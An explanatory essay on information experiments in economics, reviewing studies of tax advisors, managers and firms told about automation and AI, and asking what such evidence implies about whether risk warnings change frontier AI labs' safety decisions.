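# Does telling AI developers about risks change their safety decisions? Evidence from experiments on firms and from decisions at AI labs

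## What an information experiment on a firm measures

An information experiment gives a fact to randomly chosen participants, then compares their beliefs and choices with those of participants who did not get it. Economists use the method to learn how much people's decisions depend on their beliefs. They have told students how schooling affects earnings, households how likely a recession is, and firms how likely a tax audit is. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews this literature across economics, from tax compliance to vaccination.

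The method is relevant to whether telling AI developers about the risks of their systems changes their safety decisions. A safety decision is a choice to delay, limit, test, safeguard or withhold a model, or to move staff and money to such work. Frontier labs make the safety decisions with the widest consequences. These are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

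Information often changes what people believe about a risk, but it changes their behaviour less often, and usually by less. The randomised evidence for this comes from ordinary firms and households, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment on the safety staff of a frontier lab. For the labs, we have only records of what they did after learning of a risk, with no comparison group to show what they would have done otherwise. Some warnings will probably not change a lab's decisions, but an unchanged decision is weak evidence that the lab ignored the warning.

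### The steps between a fact and a decision

*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) describes these studies as a chain in which random assignment determines which fact a participant sees, the fact shifts a belief, and the belief shifts an outcome. In a company, that last link involves three steps. The belief has to change the person's intention, meaning what they say they or their firm will do, the intention has to lead to an action, and the action has to change what the organisation decides.

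Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Suppose a researcher at a lab sees a test result suggesting that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. The researcher may think the test was badly designed and dismiss the result. They may believe it but assume that the planned safeguards will be enough, and so not plan to act. They may plan to object but let it drop in the week before launch. Or they may object in writing, and the executives may still release the model on schedule. In that last case, the information changed what the researcher believed, intended and did, but the researcher lacked decision authority, the power to make or block the decision. An owner who reads a warning at an eight-person firm usually has that power, but the first person to read one at a lab with thousands of employees often does not.

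A belief–action gap exists when a decision-maker's belief changes but their decision does not change as their own aims would then require. A firm that learns about a risk and does nothing has no such gap if preventing the loss would cost it more than the loss itself.

### Random assignment and belief updating

In an information experiment, firms are assigned at random to see a fact or not. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the information. Simply comparing worried firms with unworried ones would be a bad test, because worried firms may also be larger, more cautious or in more trouble.

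Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers ask participants what they believe (the prior), randomly assign them to groups, and show some of them the information. They then ask for the belief again (the posterior) and record what participants do. The control group may see nothing or a different fact. In one experiment on US households, one group saw a pessimistic forecaster's probability of a recession and the other saw an optimistic forecaster's. Showing both groups a forecast has the advantage that everyone has been thinking about recessions before answering the later questions.

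In good studies, researchers also file a pre-registration, a public record of the design and planned comparisons, before they see results. In a survey with forty outcomes, a couple will appear to show effects by chance. Pre-registration makes it harder to present those as the effects the researchers set out to test.

Economists usually describe the change from prior to posterior as a weighted average:

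posterior = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal

The signal is the fact that the participant sees, and the learning rate, w, is the weight that the participant gives to that fact. A w of 0 means that the participant ignored the fact, and a w of 1 means that they fully adopted it. For example, an employer might think that software could do 40% of a clerk's tasks, read an expert figure of 100%, and then answer 53%. The employer has moved 13 points out of a possible 60, so w is about 0.22.

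That response is not unusually weak. Haaland and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.39 for inflation expectations after a professional forecast, and 0.18 for expected house prices after information about past prices. The effect also fades. In the recession experiment, the learning rate fell from 0.32 on the day to 0.13 two weeks later. Control groups' answers shift a little too, because people think harder when they hear a question twice, or correct a typing error. Researchers subtract that shift before they estimate w.

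A low learning rate may mean that people distrust the source, but it may equally mean that they already knew a lot. Someone with good prior evidence has reason to give one more figure little weight. AI safety staff could well have such evidence on many of the facts that an outsider might tell them.

### Two-stage least squares

Evidence that a fact changed beliefs does not show that the beliefs changed decisions. To estimate that second effect, researchers commonly use two-stage least squares. They first predict each participant's posterior from their randomly assigned group, then estimate how decisions vary with the predicted beliefs. Because the groups were assigned at random, this isolates the belief change caused by the information from whatever made some people more worried to begin with.

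With two groups, the estimate is the difference in planned hiring divided by the difference in average belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average belief is 53 in the informed group and 40 in the control group, and that the informed group plans to hire 2.6 percentage points less. Dividing 2.6 by 13 gives 0.2 percentage points less hiring for each point of belief. If both groups plan the same hiring, the estimate is zero, however much the information changed beliefs.

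The ratio means this only if the information affects decisions solely through the belief in question. Vilfort and Zhang mention that this condition can fail if the information also causes an emotional reaction. It can also fail if the information changes people's beliefs about related subjects. Haaland and colleagues cite a study in which news about inflation changed participants' expectations of economic growth.

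Two-stage least squares gives the most weight to people whose beliefs changed most, and Balla-Elliott argues that these are often the people for whom the belief matters least. A homeowner about to refinance has already looked up house prices, so a researcher's figure hardly changes their belief, though their decision depends heavily on it. When Balla-Elliott re-estimated six published studies to give everyone equal weight, the average effect was larger in five, and in two of them it more than doubled. Vilfort and Zhang found a different problem, which can make estimates too large. Some common versions of the method, where the control group sees nothing, can give certain participants negative weight. In their reanalysis of an experiment on firms and macroeconomic forecasts, correcting this cut the estimates for three outcomes to between one third and two thirds of their original size. The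 method is still useful despite these problems, but the size of any single estimate is less certain than its reported precision suggests.

A null result, an estimate that researchers cannot distinguish from zero, needs similar care. Null results are common even when beliefs have changed a lot. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment on social mobility that added 9.7 percentage points to participants' estimates of a poor child's chance of staying poor, but had essentially no average effect on the policies they favoured. How much a null result rules out depends on its confidence interval, the range of effects that the data still allow. An interval from −1 to +1 percentage points rules out any meaningful change in hiring, whereas one from −15 to +15 rules out very little. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 participants per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect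 of 0.15 standard deviations. A frontier lab could not easily supply two groups of that size from its safety staff.

### Why stated plans are weak evidence

Many information experiments measure intentions but not behaviour, because asking an employer about next year's hiring is easier than waiting a year to count the hires. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions and looked at what those people then did. As McDermott (2016) summarises the result, a change in intention of 0.66 standard deviations led to a change in behaviour of 0.36, a little over half as much. In a recent review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) similarly conclude that medium-sized changes in intention produce small changes in behaviour. These results concern individuals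 deciding about their own conduct. In a company, colleagues, budgets and superiors also affect whether an intention is carried out, so there is little reason to expect behaviour to follow intentions more closely there.

Participants may also answer to please the researcher, which economists call a demand effect. An AI developer who has just read a page about catastrophic risk can guess which answer to a question about safety spending looks good. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tested how large this effect can be by deliberately hinting at the answer they wanted in 11 standard tasks. Their bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they call probably modest. That is modest compared with a large effect on beliefs, but it is almost as big as the 0.15 standard deviations that Haaland and colleagues want a study to be able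 to detect. A small shift in stated plans could therefore be entirely a demand effect.

Researchers guard against demand effects in several ways. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on how warnings affect people who ask chatbots about their health, told participants that the study was about general attitudes to using AI for health information and explained its real purpose only afterwards. Other researchers run a follow-up survey that looks like an unrelated study. The best defence is to observe a decision with real consequences, such as posting a vacancy, selling a house or, at a lab, moving a launch date. Demand effects mostly push answers towards the change the researcher seems to want, so they cast more doubt on a reported change in plans than on a report of no change.

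### When a new belief should change a decision

Weather forecasters have long known that better information has value only if it changes what someone does. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the rule for someone who would lose L in bad weather but can pay C for protection. They should pay when the probability of bad weather times L exceeds C. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, they should pay once the probability passes 10%.

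A safety measure seldom removes the whole danger, so the rule needs one more term. A firm that looks only to its own costs should act when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of harm, r the share of the harm that the measure removes, L the loss that the firm itself would bear, and C the cost of the measure, including the cost of delay. Dividing through gives the threshold: act when p exceeds C / (r × L).

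In an invented example, a lab would lose $2 billion if its model caused a certain kind of accident. A safeguard would halve the chance of the accident (r = 0.5) and cost $50 million, including sales lost to a later launch. The threshold is $50 million divided by $1 billion (half the loss), or 5%. A warning that triples the lab's estimate from 1% to 3% should not change its decision, but one that raises the estimate from 4% to 6% should, although both increases are two points.

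External harm is loss that falls on people outside the firm and that the firm does not pay for. If there is also $20 billion of external harm, L rises to $22 billion when everyone's losses are counted, and the threshold drops to about 0.45%.

| Estimated chance of harm | Expected saving to the firm | Expected saving to everyone | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $110 million | $50 million |
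| 3% | $30 million | $330 million | $50 million |
| 4% | $40 million | $440 million | $50 million |
| 6% | $60 million | $660 million | $50 million |

At 1%, the safeguard's benefit to society is already more than twice its cost, but the firm has no financial reason to buy it. Telling the firm that the true figure is 3% would not give it one, but making it pay for more of the harm would.

Negligence law tries to make firms bear the cost of the harm they do to others. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of precautions with the probability of an accident times the injury it would do. His formula resembles the forecasters' rule, except that the loss includes injury to others. But Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that an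 AI company cannot pay out more than it has, so in a large enough catastrophe the victims bear the rest of the loss.

A lab that doesn't change a decision after a warning may therefore have weighed the risk correctly and remained below its threshold for acting. It may have been below that threshold only because most of the loss would fall on other people. Or its own aims may have called for a change that it didn't make, which is a true belief–action gap. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs some idea of r, L and C as well as the lab's beliefs and decisions. A large experiment helps a little more than a single release decision by one lab, because if thresholds differ widely among a thousand firms, a big shift in belief should push some of them past their thresholds. A precise null result would then need explaining.

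### Automation risk and safety risk

In the best-known of the firm experiments, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025, *Beliefs about Bots*) told German tax advisors how much of the work in their profession computers could do. The advisors raised their estimates but left their hiring plans unchanged. The figures measured automation risk, the share of an occupation's core tasks that a computer could perform fully automatically with current technology. Brüll and colleagues stress that this measures technical feasibility and does not forecast job losses. It also does not measure harm to anyone outside the firm.

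Safety risk is the chance that an AI system will cause harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Much of that harm would fall on people outside the lab that built the system. An employer who learns that automation risk is higher than expected may have learned of a way to make money, and has no obvious reason to stop hiring clerks as long as clients keep coming. A lab that learns that safety risk is higher than expected has learned something bad about its own product, and acting on it takes money and time. Unchanged hiring after news about automation risk therefore doesn't measure how often a lab would leave a release unchanged after news about safety risk.

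## German tax advisors: told about automation, hiring unchanged

Brüll and colleagues ran their experiment on German tax advisors between November 2024 and April 2025. The expert figures raised the advisors' estimates of automation risk (not of harm to others) by roughly 10 points but did not detectably change hiring or dismissals. Most respondents ran their own small firms, so they usually had the authority to act on what they learned.

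The null result is weaker than it first appears, because most of its statistical precision comes from pre-existing differences between firms. Even a very precise null result would not establish a gap between the advisors' beliefs and their actions, since they had good business reasons to keep hiring.

### How the experiment worked

Brüll and colleagues emailed over 80,000 addresses from the official register of tax advisors, which lists everyone licensed in Germany. After they removed retirees, professors, corporate tax departments and implausible answers, 1,736 respondents remained, about 2% of the addresses. The respondents' average age was 51, three quarters were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million. They mostly resembled the profession in age, sex and region, though people who finish a survey about AI may be more interested in it than their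 colleagues.

The survey opened with a video of Hartmut Schwab, president of the Federal Chamber of Tax Advisors. He said that ChatGPT had narrowly passed an exam for tax clerks, and asked whether AI would put the profession out of work or solve its shortage of skilled staff. The control group also saw the video, so the experiment measures the effect of adding experts' figures to what Schwab had just told everyone.

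Respondents then estimated what percentage of the core work in four occupations a computer could do. They were randomly assigned, with equal probability, to one of four groups. One group saw expert scores for the two less skilled occupations, tax clerks (100%) and certified tax assistants (80%). Another saw the scores for tax advisors (62%) and auditors (57%). A third saw all four, and the control group saw only its own answers. In the three informed groups, an animated chart showed each respondent's estimate first and then the expert score beside it. Everyone then estimated all four occupations again on a new screen, without being able to return to their earlier answers, and answered questions about their firm's plans.

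The scores come from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Experts judge each of an occupation's core tasks, and every task counts equally in the score, no matter how much of the working day it takes. Tax clerks score 100% because software already exists for bookkeeping, payroll, VAT filing and record keeping, and much of it is older than generative AI.

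The study's pre-registration, *Automation and White Collar Employers* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2024), lists hiring and separation plans, wages, training and the search for information about AI tools among its main outcomes. It does not mention vacancy postings or plans to adopt AI by name.

### What the advisors came to believe

At first, 99.3% of participants gave an estimate below the expert score for clerks, as did 97.7% for advisors, 93.9% for assistants and 89.1% for auditors. The figure for clerks is less striking than it looks because no estimate could exceed 100%. In the group that saw all four scores, the average estimate rose by 13.1 points for clerks, 9.1 for advisors, 12.2 for assistants and 9.3 for auditors. The control group's estimates hardly changed.

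Brüll and colleagues estimated learning rates from how much the information narrowed the differences between respondents. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.12 to a score of 100%. Someone who starts at 20% moves up 9.6 points and someone who starts at 80% moves up 2.4, so the gap between them shrinks by 12%. In the group that saw all four scores, the differences between estimates for clerks shrank by about that much. For tax advisors, the narrowing was indistinguishable from zero.

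By this measure, the respondents, 98% of whom were tax advisors, learned least about their own job. They may have known more about it beforehand, like Balla-Elliott's homeowner who is about to refinance. But they did respond to the figure for their own occupation, raising their average estimate by 9 points. They seem to have raised their estimates by a similar amount wherever they started, which the weighted-average formula describes badly. They may have treated the score as a hint that computers could do more than they had assumed, without taking the number itself very seriously.

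Oddly, respondents who saw only the scores for advisors and auditors raised their estimates for clerks more than respondents who saw the clerks' own score. The difference is 8.6 points between respondents with the same initial estimate, according to the simpler of the published regressions. Brüll and colleagues interpret such spillovers as people generalising from one tax job to another. Perhaps many advisors found the clerks' score of 100% absurd, while the 62% score for their own job made them reconsider their estimates for clerks. Accidentally swapping the two groups' labels would produce the same pattern. Neither explanation affects the group that saw all four scores. Brüll and colleagues use that group's average belief changes to express the size of every effect below.

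### What they planned and did

Respondents in the control group planned, on average, to hire new staff equal to 13.58% of their workforce between 2025 and 2027. Their average figure for dismissals was 23.05%, but this is not really a forecast, because the question asked how many employees the firm would dismiss or move to new work if automation could replace tasks. Brüll and colleagues found that telling respondents about automation had small effects on hiring and dismissals, neither distinguishable from zero.

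The overall hiring result combines estimates that differ by occupation. Higher predicted beliefs about clerks were associated with lower planned hiring, and this was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the positive estimates for the other three occupations offset it. Brüll and colleagues warn against interpreting the four estimates separately, because the information changed all four beliefs together.

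To compare firms' plans with their behaviour, the researchers matched respondents by name and address to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements. The estimated effect on the probability of posting a vacancy between April and August 2025 was +0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.19 to +0.50). Only 1.3% of firms in the control group posted one.

Other answers changed more. The share of respondents who planned to adopt AI tools rose by 9.4 points, from 71%. The share who planned staff training in automation rose by about 5 points, from 76%, and the share who saw automation as an opportunity rose by 5.4 points, from 72%. Respondents also became more likely to say that automation had created new kinds of work, such as writing prompts for AI (up 4.8 points) or supporting legal software (up 3.9 points). Expected revenue growth from AI rose by 1.6 points and expected profit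 growth by 2.6 points, but planned wage increases rose by only 0.3 points. The share who clicked on a link in the survey to a page about AI tools for tax work rose by 2.4 points, from 81%.

These outcomes differ in how much they reveal about decisions. The questions about revenue and profit asked how much the use of AI would change them. An advisor who has just raised their estimate of what computers can do will naturally raise those answers too, because they express almost the same belief. Training and adoption plans are intentions, but respondents may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for and given it. De Quidt and colleagues' average bound on that effect, 0.13 standard deviations, would be 5.6 points for the training question, more than the effect Brüll and colleagues report. Clicking a link is behaviour, but it takes only a few seconds. Vacancies are the only outcome on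 which a firm would spend serious money.

After receiving the information, firms that already used AI regularly planned less hiring and fewer dismissals, while other firms' staffing plans changed little. Brüll and colleagues suggest that regular users expected to grow without adding staff in proportion. If that is right, news about automation may affect hiring mainly at firms that already know how to use the technology. There was no such difference in employment plans by firm size or by the respondent's age.

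### How much the null results rule out

Brüll and colleagues conclude that the confidence interval for vacancies excludes even moderate effects. But its upper end, 0.50 percentage points, is more than a third of the 1.3% base, so an increase of that relative size remains possible. The lower end would rule out a fall of more than about 15%, which matters more to anyone worried about lost jobs.

But the interval is surprisingly narrow for an event this rare. The vacancy regression covers 1,408 firms, and its results imply that only about 15 of them posted a vacancy. At a rate of 1.3%, a control group of roughly 350 firms would include four or five of those. One more firm posting a vacancy would have raised the control group's rate by nearly 0.3 percentage points, about twice the estimated effect.

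A plain comparison of informed firms with the control group, relying on random assignment alone, would be less precise than the published estimate. Its standard error would be about 0.63 points with all 1,736 firms, three quarters of them informed, and about 0.70 with the 1,408 firms in the regression. The published standard error is 0.18. With a standard error of 0.70, the confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate, so the comparison could not rule out vacancies disappearing altogether or doubling.

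The vacancy data also appear to miss most hiring. A firm with nine employees that plans to hire 13.58% of its workforce over three years would hire about 1.2 people. If hiring is spread evenly, that is about one hire per seven firms every four months, roughly ten times the share of firms that posted a vacancy. Some firms probably recruit through acquaintances or their own websites, and matching by name and address may miss others. Advisors who answered in November 2024 had also received the information about five months before the count of vacancies began. Nobody measured their beliefs again, so its effect may have faded by then, as it did within two weeks in the recession experiment.

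Hiring plans are a better test, because every firm could report them and they extend to 2027. But only 1,089 respondents appear in that regression, so a plain comparison would have a standard error of about 1.1 points and a confidence interval of about ±2.2 points. If informed firms had cut their planned hiring by 13%, in line with the 13-point rise in their estimates for clerks, the fall would be 1.8 points, and a plain comparison would probably not detect it. The effect would have to be about 3.1 points, or nearly a quarter of all planned hiring, to have an 80% chance of detection.

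In their pre-registration, Brüll and colleagues expected that 400 respondents per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or 3.2 points of planned hiring. They reached that number overall, but only about 270 per group remain in the hiring regression.

### Where the precision comes from

When researchers use priors to predict posteriors in the first stage of two-stage least squares, they isolate the effect of random assignment only if they also control for priors in the second stage. The standard specification that Vilfort and Zhang describe includes the same control variables in both stages, and Balla-Elliott describes controlling linearly for the prior as general practice.

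Brüll and colleagues use the priors only in the first stage. They predict each respondent's four posteriors from the group, the four priors and combinations of group and prior, then estimate how plans vary with the predicted posteriors. The published second-stage tables list only the four predicted posteriors and a constant. Their general equation also allows controls such as firm characteristics, but they report that leaving these out makes almost no difference.

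For example, the control group received no expert figures, yet advisors in it who started with higher estimates get higher predicted posteriors. The regression treats this difference as an effect of the experiment. The results therefore largely compare firms that already thought computers could do a lot with firms that thought they could do little.

Brüll and colleagues argue in an appendix that they need no further controls, because any other difference between firms affects the posterior only through the prior. That may be true of the posterior, but those differences can also affect the firm's plans directly. For example, an owner who enjoys new software may think that computers can do most of a clerk's work and also plan to buy more software, whether or not they see an expert's figure.

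Their main robustness check has the same problem. They compare the two-stage results with what they call reduced-form estimates and find close agreement. A reduced form normally compares the outcomes of informed and uninformed participants directly, without using beliefs. Theirs is the coefficient on the prior, which in their equation measures how plans vary with prior beliefs among firms in the control group. The two methods would likely agree if both mostly picked up the same pre-existing relationship.

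A rough calculation suggests that the priors account for nearly all of the extra precision. Brüll and colleagues report that posteriors typically have a standard deviation about twice the average belief change. Their first-stage regressions explain between 65% and 71% of the variance in posteriors. Treating the four beliefs as one for simplicity, the predicted posteriors have a standard deviation of about 1.65 times the average change (2 × √0.68). Random assignment alone, with three quarters of firms informed, would give only 0.43 times the average change (√(0.75 × 0.25)). The standard error shrinks in proportion:

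0.70 × 0.43 / 1.65 ≈ 0.18

This matches the published figure. It also implies that only about 7% of the variance in predicted beliefs comes from the experiment itself.

The positive results depend on the same method. The table below shows the reported effects next to the approximate standard error of a simple comparison. The standard errors were calculated from the published means, standard deviations and numbers of respondents, assuming that three quarters of respondents were in informed groups.

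| Outcome | Respondents | Reported effect (points) | Standard error of a plain comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring, share of staff | 1,089 | none detected | 1.1 |
| Planned dismissals, share of staff | 1,043 | none detected | 1.8 |
| Posted a vacancy | 1,408 | +0.15 | 0.7 |
| Plans to adopt AI tools | 301 | +9.4 | 6.0 |
| Plans to train staff | 1,388 | about +5 | 2.7 |
| Expected revenue change from AI | 851 | +1.6 | 1.9 |
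| Expected profit change from AI | 843 | +2.6 | 1.3 |
| Planned wage change | 1,285 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Clicked on link about AI tools | 1,405 | +2.4 | 2.4 |

An effect usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. None of the increases clearly meets that standard, although profit and training come close. The number of respondents for AI adoption is uncertain, because one appendix table gives 301 and another gives 1,408. The table with 301 seems the better match for the 9.4 points, since it groups adoption with link clicks and vacancies, as Brüll and colleagues do when they report that result.

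The effects may still be real, but the claim that other plans changed while hiring stayed the same has less experimental support than the reported p-values suggest. The increases are more doubtful than the unchanged hiring, because enthusiasm for technology could easily produce high priors, adoption plans and optimism about profits together. Pre-existing differences between firms could also hide a real effect on hiring. In the sample, 39% of firms with more than ten employees never used AI, compared with over two thirds of those with three or fewer. If firms that believe in automation also tend to be growing, their extra hiring could cancel out a cut that the information caused.

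Brüll and colleagues could settle much of this with their existing data by adding the four priors to the second stage or by publishing the plain difference in hiring plans between the groups. Vilfort and Zhang warn that two-stage least squares generally cannot separate the effects of several beliefs when a group receives several facts at once. Brüll and colleagues reduce that problem by reporting one combined effect for all four occupations, but the plain difference would avoid it.

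### Reasons to keep hiring

A better estimate might also find no change in hiring. That would be a belief–action gap only if the advisors, given the scores they had seen, would have met their own aims better with fewer staff, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The most obvious explanation is the labour shortage. In 2023, Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk and about two for every unemployed tax advisor. A firm that needs two clerks but can find only one may welcome software that does some of the work and still want to hire that clerk. Schwab had just suggested this use of AI in the video shown to everyone in the study.

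A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard tax services, so a firm that becomes more productive earns more mainly by serving more clients. Brüll and colleagues found that respondents expected revenue per hour to rise for all four occupations, with the largest increase, 7.3 points, for clerks. A clerk who brings in more revenue is worth more to the firm, so it is unclear in advance whether automation should lead a rational employer to hire more clerks or fewer. Some firms could hire more and others fewer, and the two responses could cancel out in the average.

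The law and clients' expectations both limit how far software can replace people. Only licensed advisors may prepare certain filings, such as those for limited liability companies. When asked why firms were still hiring clerks whose tasks a computer could do, survey respondents often called tax advice a "people's business" in which clients want personal explanations and confidentiality. Some clients still deliver a year's receipts in a box and expect somebody to sort them. The federal chamber of tax advisors (BStBK) also says in its AI guidance that the technology speeds up advisors' work without replacing them.

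The expert scores themselves gave employers little reason to change course, because the advisors already knew from experience that tasks software can do are not always automated in practice. Bookkeeping and payroll software had been on sale for years, yet their firms still employed clerks and could not find enough of them. An employer could accept that a computer could perform every task on a clerk's official list and still reasonably expect to need as many clerks next year. Evidence from Denmark suggests that this expectation was sensible at the time. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose study Brüll and colleagues cite, found no measurable change in hours or earnings two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

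Timing can explain only part of the lack of change in hiring. Firms usually have to buy a tool and learn to use it before they can change their staffing, so four months of vacancy data would miss most of the response. But the hiring question covered three years, so a firm that expected to need fewer people by 2027 could have said so.

Some advisors may have concluded that they would be better off with fewer clerks but kept hiring out of habit or to avoid a difficult conversation with their staff. Researchers can't identify them from the survey, because it had no question about how many employees would be best for the firm if the expert scores were right. With that answer, researchers could compare the number each owner thought best with the number the owner planned. A difference between the two would be much better evidence of a belief–action gap than an unchanged average.

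## Other firm experiments in which new beliefs did or did not change decisions

Other experiments on firms had more varied results than the one on German tax advisors. In the United States and Britain, managers who watched a video about AI replacing workers said they would use less AI. Italian firms that learned how many of their competitors used AI or robots planned to adopt more robots, but not detectably more AI. In Germany, information about AI made firms more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who received it had a lot of say over decisions.

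Most of these results are about what firms planned to do, and only a few researchers later checked what the firms did. None of the researchers told a firm that its own product might harm people.

### Evidence that AI replaces workers

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like the German one, which they report in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. In November 2025 they used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to survey 1,995 managers who each supervised at least one employee. About half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom.

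Each manager watched one of three videos, assigned at random and each about two minutes long. The control video gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are based. The second summarised studies in which AI made workers more productive, and the third summarised evidence that AI displaces workers. The managers then answered questions, mostly on five-point scales, about how likely they were to expand or reduce their team's use of AI, whether they would argue for more AI in their organisation, and how their team's headcount would change over the next year.

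The displacement video lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it by 0.44. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average. The video also lowered staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, mainly among the Americans, but didn't change managers' willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs.

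These results are differences between randomly assigned groups, adjusted only for country, so managers' existing enthusiasm for technology can't explain them, though it could explain the German study's results. The effects on AI plans are about three times the average bound that de Quidt and colleagues put on demand effects, so a wish to please the researchers probably explains only part of them. It could explain more of the staffing result. The managers gave all their answers within minutes of watching the video, and nobody has checked whether they went on to use less AI.

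Managers who saw the video planned to buy less AI and employ fewer people, whereas an employer who concluded from it that AI could cheaply replace staff would plan to buy more AI. Merritt and colleagues attribute about 40% of the fall in intended adoption to managers seeing fewer benefits in AI, and another 30% to their seeing more risks. These two beliefs account for little of the fall in staffing intentions. This breakdown is less reliable than the main result because the researchers did not randomise managers' beliefs about AI's benefits and risks. The video might, for example, have put some managers in a gloomy mood that made them lower their estimates of AI's benefits, their planned adoption and next year's headcount together.

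The tax advisors' plans to adopt AI tools moved in the opposite direction, rising by 9.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. One possible reason is that the two groups received different information. The advisors watched a video in which the president of their chamber raised the possibility that AI would relieve their staff shortage, then saw figures for how much of a job a computer could do. The managers saw evidence about workers losing out.

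The two groups also had different incentives to adopt AI. Most of the advisors owned their firms and would keep any extra profit. Middle managers may see little of the money AI saves, and they have to work with the people it might replace. Managers who had been planning to enlarge their teams cut their AI adoption plans the most, which would make sense if they were protecting those teams. But part of the difference between the two groups' results may be noise, since a plain comparison of the advisors' adoption plans would have a standard error of about 6 points.

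It is also unclear whether the two studies disagree about staffing. Among the tax advisors, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 3.2 points of planned hiring, which is close to the smallest effect that a simple comparison of the advisors would reliably detect.

The productivity video had no significant average effect on any of the managers' plans, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out average effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most managers had little to learn from it, since over 70% already had a positive view of AI and about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. The video did increase willingness to argue for AI, by about 0.2 standard deviations, among managers whose teams rarely used AI. Only 13% of managers overall had expected AI mainly to displace labour, so most did not already believe the displacement video's message.

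### Decision authority

The best evidence that information leads to action comes from *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025), which used a large German business survey that questions the same firms repeatedly. The trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), planned a June 2024 experiment on about 6,000 firms in three equal groups. Firms in one group would read about recent studies in which generative AI substantially raised productivity. Firms in another would learn what share of firms in their industry used AI, according to the previous year's survey. The control group would receive no information.

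Both kinds of information raised firms' estimates of how much AI could improve productivity, whether their initial estimates were low or high. Respondents did not become more certain. The tax advisors had responded in much the same way to the figure for their own occupation, as if it were a general hint.

Menkhoff found that a year later, firms whose beliefs had risen because of the information were more likely to have adopted AI, provided that the respondent had high decision authority. This is stronger evidence than a stated plan because, although some firms may exaggerate their use of AI, few respondents would still be trying to please a researcher over a paragraph they had read twelve months earlier. The belief also had to matter enough, or last long enough, to affect the decision despite a year of budgets and competing priorities.

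The role of authority is less certain, because Menkhoff randomised the information but not the respondents' authority. In a small firm the owner often fills in the questionnaire, while in a large one someone in the finance department may do it. If small firms can start using AI more quickly, they would show a larger effect even if authority made no difference. The public part of the registration also does not mention a comparison by decision authority. That makes the finding somewhat more likely to be a chance result in one subgroup, although authority is an obvious factor to examine in such a study.

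Evidence from Merritt and colleagues seems to point the other way. Their productivity video increased advocacy of AI among managers with less authority over technology. But those managers also tended to be less familiar with AI, so they had more to learn. And people argue for AI when they cannot simply decide to buy it. Both findings could be right, because learning about AI may well make someone with little authority a keener advocate without making their firm adopt it any sooner.

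Formal rank also does not always show who can stop a decision. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in Pakistani football factories, where workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it. Few factories adopted it, although it would clearly have been profitable. The owners had formal authority but depended on their workers for information. In an organisation like that, informing the person at the top may change little unless the information comes directly from someone with no reason to distort it.

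### What competitors are doing

Firms watch their rivals, partly to avoid falling behind and partly because a rival's purchase suggests that a technology works. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on this behavior, run within the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions in spring 2025. The owner or chief executive usually answers or helps with the survey in smaller firms, and a senior finance executive does in larger ones.

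Each firm first estimated what share of similar firms used robots or AI. A randomly chosen half then learned the actual share among firms of their size in their sector, calculated from the previous year's survey. All firms then predicted the share for 2027 and stated their own plans for that year.

The firms had underestimated their competitors. In the control group, 93% of estimates were at least 2.5 points too low, and the average estimate was 24.6 points too low. Learning the true figure raised firms' predictions for 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4% and the share planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%, an increase of 6.7 points (p = 0.029). Plans to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

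The null results for AI don't rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, the upper ends of the 90% confidence intervals. With about 1,540 firms in each group, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, but the published intervals imply one of about 3.2. The main reason is probably the survey weights, which make the results representative of Italian firms but count some respondents much more than others.

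Cullen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effect on AI was clearly weaker than the effect on robots, but their figures don't establish this. The estimates for robots and generative AI differ by 6.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.4 if the two estimates were independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because the same firms answered both questions, but confirming the conclusion would require a direct test of the difference. The result for robots is also one of three, and its p-value of 0.029 is above the 0.017 threshold set by the simplest correction for testing three outcomes.

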